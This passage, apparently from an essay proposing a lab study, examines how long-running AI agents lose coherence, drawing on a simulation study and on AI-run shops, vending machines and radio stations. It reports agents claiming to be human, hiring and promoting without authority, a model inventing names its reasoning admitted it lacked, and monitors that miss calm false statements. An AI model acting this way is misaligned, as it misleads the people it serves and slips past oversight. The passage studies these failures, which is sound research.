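Rath simulated 847 business workflows, such as financial analysis and compliance monitoring, with a median length of 127 interactions between agents. He modeled the agents on the behavior of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and his settings determined which answers counted as correct. The results therefore show what follows from his assumptions about how agents decay. The small p-values don't make the results stronger, because simulating more workflows can make any built-in difference significant.

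Part of the comparison is also circular. Rath combines 12 measures, including how often agents agree and how often a person has to step in, into a stability index. He then finds that systems with low scores have more conflicts and need more human intervention than systems with high scores, which is to some extent true by construction.

The limitations section is the most likely to mislead. It describes the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services and mentions observation periods of up to 18 months, which implies that real systems were observed for that long. A reader who saw only that section would reasonably take the 42% as a field measurement, but the abstract and methods make clear that it is a projection.

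The method may still be useful to the lab. Rath takes an agent's first 20 interactions as its baseline and compares later stretches of 50 interactions with it. Applied to real logs, this would show when an agent's behavior changes, but not why. Retaliation and a garbled note could both lower an agent's stability score, so the lab would still need its regular check of stated stock against true stock.

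### What came back after upgrades

Anthropic's office shop, a real business, did better after its model was upgraded. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop and lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In the second phase, Anthropic moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared.

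The agent was still eager to please. After a staff member reported thefts, it offered that person a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that an employee had become chief executive. A second agent, which Anthropic had added to enforce financial discipline, approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful causes much of this behavior. If so, the eagerness to please is a disposition that persisted through two upgrades.

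Coherence loss took a new form. The two agents sometimes chatted all night, and their messages turned into celebrations of "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs describes a similar pattern, in which agents' language becomes more grandiose over time, especially when they write to each other. In one case, when staff had not responded to refund requests for about half an hour, the chief executive agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, described this as the destruction of the business and created many useless notes and tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made a similar mistake in Vending-Bench when it treated a late delivery as the end of its company.

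Anthropic eventually stopped the all-night chats with firmer prompts. It also gave the shopkeeper better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, and required it to check prices and delivery times before answering customers. Meanwhile, employees grew tired of trying to trick it. Nobody can say how much of the shop's improvement came from the newer models, because the tools, prompts and customers' behavior also changed.

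The radio stations show that an upgrade can fix one failure or introduce another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had turned its station toward political activism and tried to quit, and the station became more stable after moving to Claude Opus 4.7. Grok had repeated the same weather message every three minutes for 84 days, or about 40,000 times. After the switch to Grok 4.3, its speech sounded more natural, but only about 3% of its 5,404 messages contained any spoken text. Gemini 3.1 Pro got worse without an upgrade, using the phrase "Stay in the manifest" in 99% of its broadcasts for 84 days.

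By June 2026, Petersson doubted that people could run a vending machine much better than an agent. But in a trial with about 25 *Fortune* journalists, his company's agent lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and rushed to order everything the night before the deadline. Lichtenberg reports that the goods arrived just in time. The early vending agents had also acted on false beliefs about their orders, but the agent in this trial recovered before any lasting damage. Petersson blamed the number of simultaneous requests, which suggests that the lab should vary how much its agents handle at once as well as how long they play.

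Nextgov reports that the café's agent, running on GPT-5.5, also forgot to tell people about a 150-person event it had booked, and gave up a game of chess because it could not remember where the pieces were. These are anecdotes from one workplace, and they do not show whether the model or its scaffold caused the failures.

Operators may not notice such failures. At its vending machines, Andon Labs used other agents to watch for misconduct, but to save money it showed them only short, overlapping stretches of the record. Such a monitor can catch an obviously harmful message and still miss a calm, false statement that contradicts something from much earlier. Andon Labs concedes that deception can be hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness. Sometimes the agent's written reasoning shows which one occurred. When someone from Andon Labs asked for the names of a pricing team's members,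 the small OpenAI model wrote in its reasoning that it had no names and then invented four.

### Whether these findings will expire

A funder could object that the results of such a study will be out of date before they help anyone. Grok 4.1 Fast ruined its world in spring 2026, and xAI had reached Grok 4.7 by September. If coherence keeps improving, an operator with a confused agent can buy a better one. Andon Labs does replace its models quickly, which suggests that at least some operators don't keep old ones for long.

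The specific numbers will go out of date, and nobody should expect the next group of Grok agents to die within days. But an operator only needs a finding to hold while the model is in use. The last logged day in Emergence World was April 14, and Akkil and colleagues published in May. A study published that quickly can reach people who are still running the same models, unlike one that takes a year.

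Groups that mix older and newer models will also keep the older models' failures. In the lab's 200-round game, with the two derailing rates from before, 82% of games have no derailment if all ten agents derail on 0.01% of turns. If one of them is an older model that derails on 0.1% of turns, the figure falls to 68%, and that agent accounts for more than half of the group's risk. An operator who upgrades nine agents out of ten therefore gets much less benefit than they might expect. Other failures start outside the model, as when a scaffold drops a rule while condensing the history, or when a town's records list a resident who doesn't exist.

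Operators would still have risks to study if agents stopped losing coherence, because sustained coherence brings dangers of its own. Agents that can keep track of a plan can also keep a price cartel going, and METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had coordinated in large numbers during a July attack. A lab that has learned to tell from its logs whether an agent was confused or acting intentionally could use the same checks on coherent agents.

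The objection still applies to a lab that only wants to list the mistakes of one cheap model. Before starting, the lab should ask the operators it hopes to help which models they use, how long they keep them and whether their agents deal with other companies' agents. If the operators upgrade every two months and use only the strongest models, the lab would do better to choose another project.

If the study is worth doing, the lab has to change its design. It should run the game on the models that operators use, without the stock ledger, and let each game continue after an agent derails. It can then record how long the agent takes to recover and how many units its neighbors lose in the meantime. It should also test upgrades in the middle of a game, because Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded businesses that were already running. The lab can save a game when an agent's notes list a stock of 900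 but the real stock is 400, then replace the model and continue. If the new model relies on the old notes, the upgrade has not repaired the agent, and the operator would have to check the notes as well.
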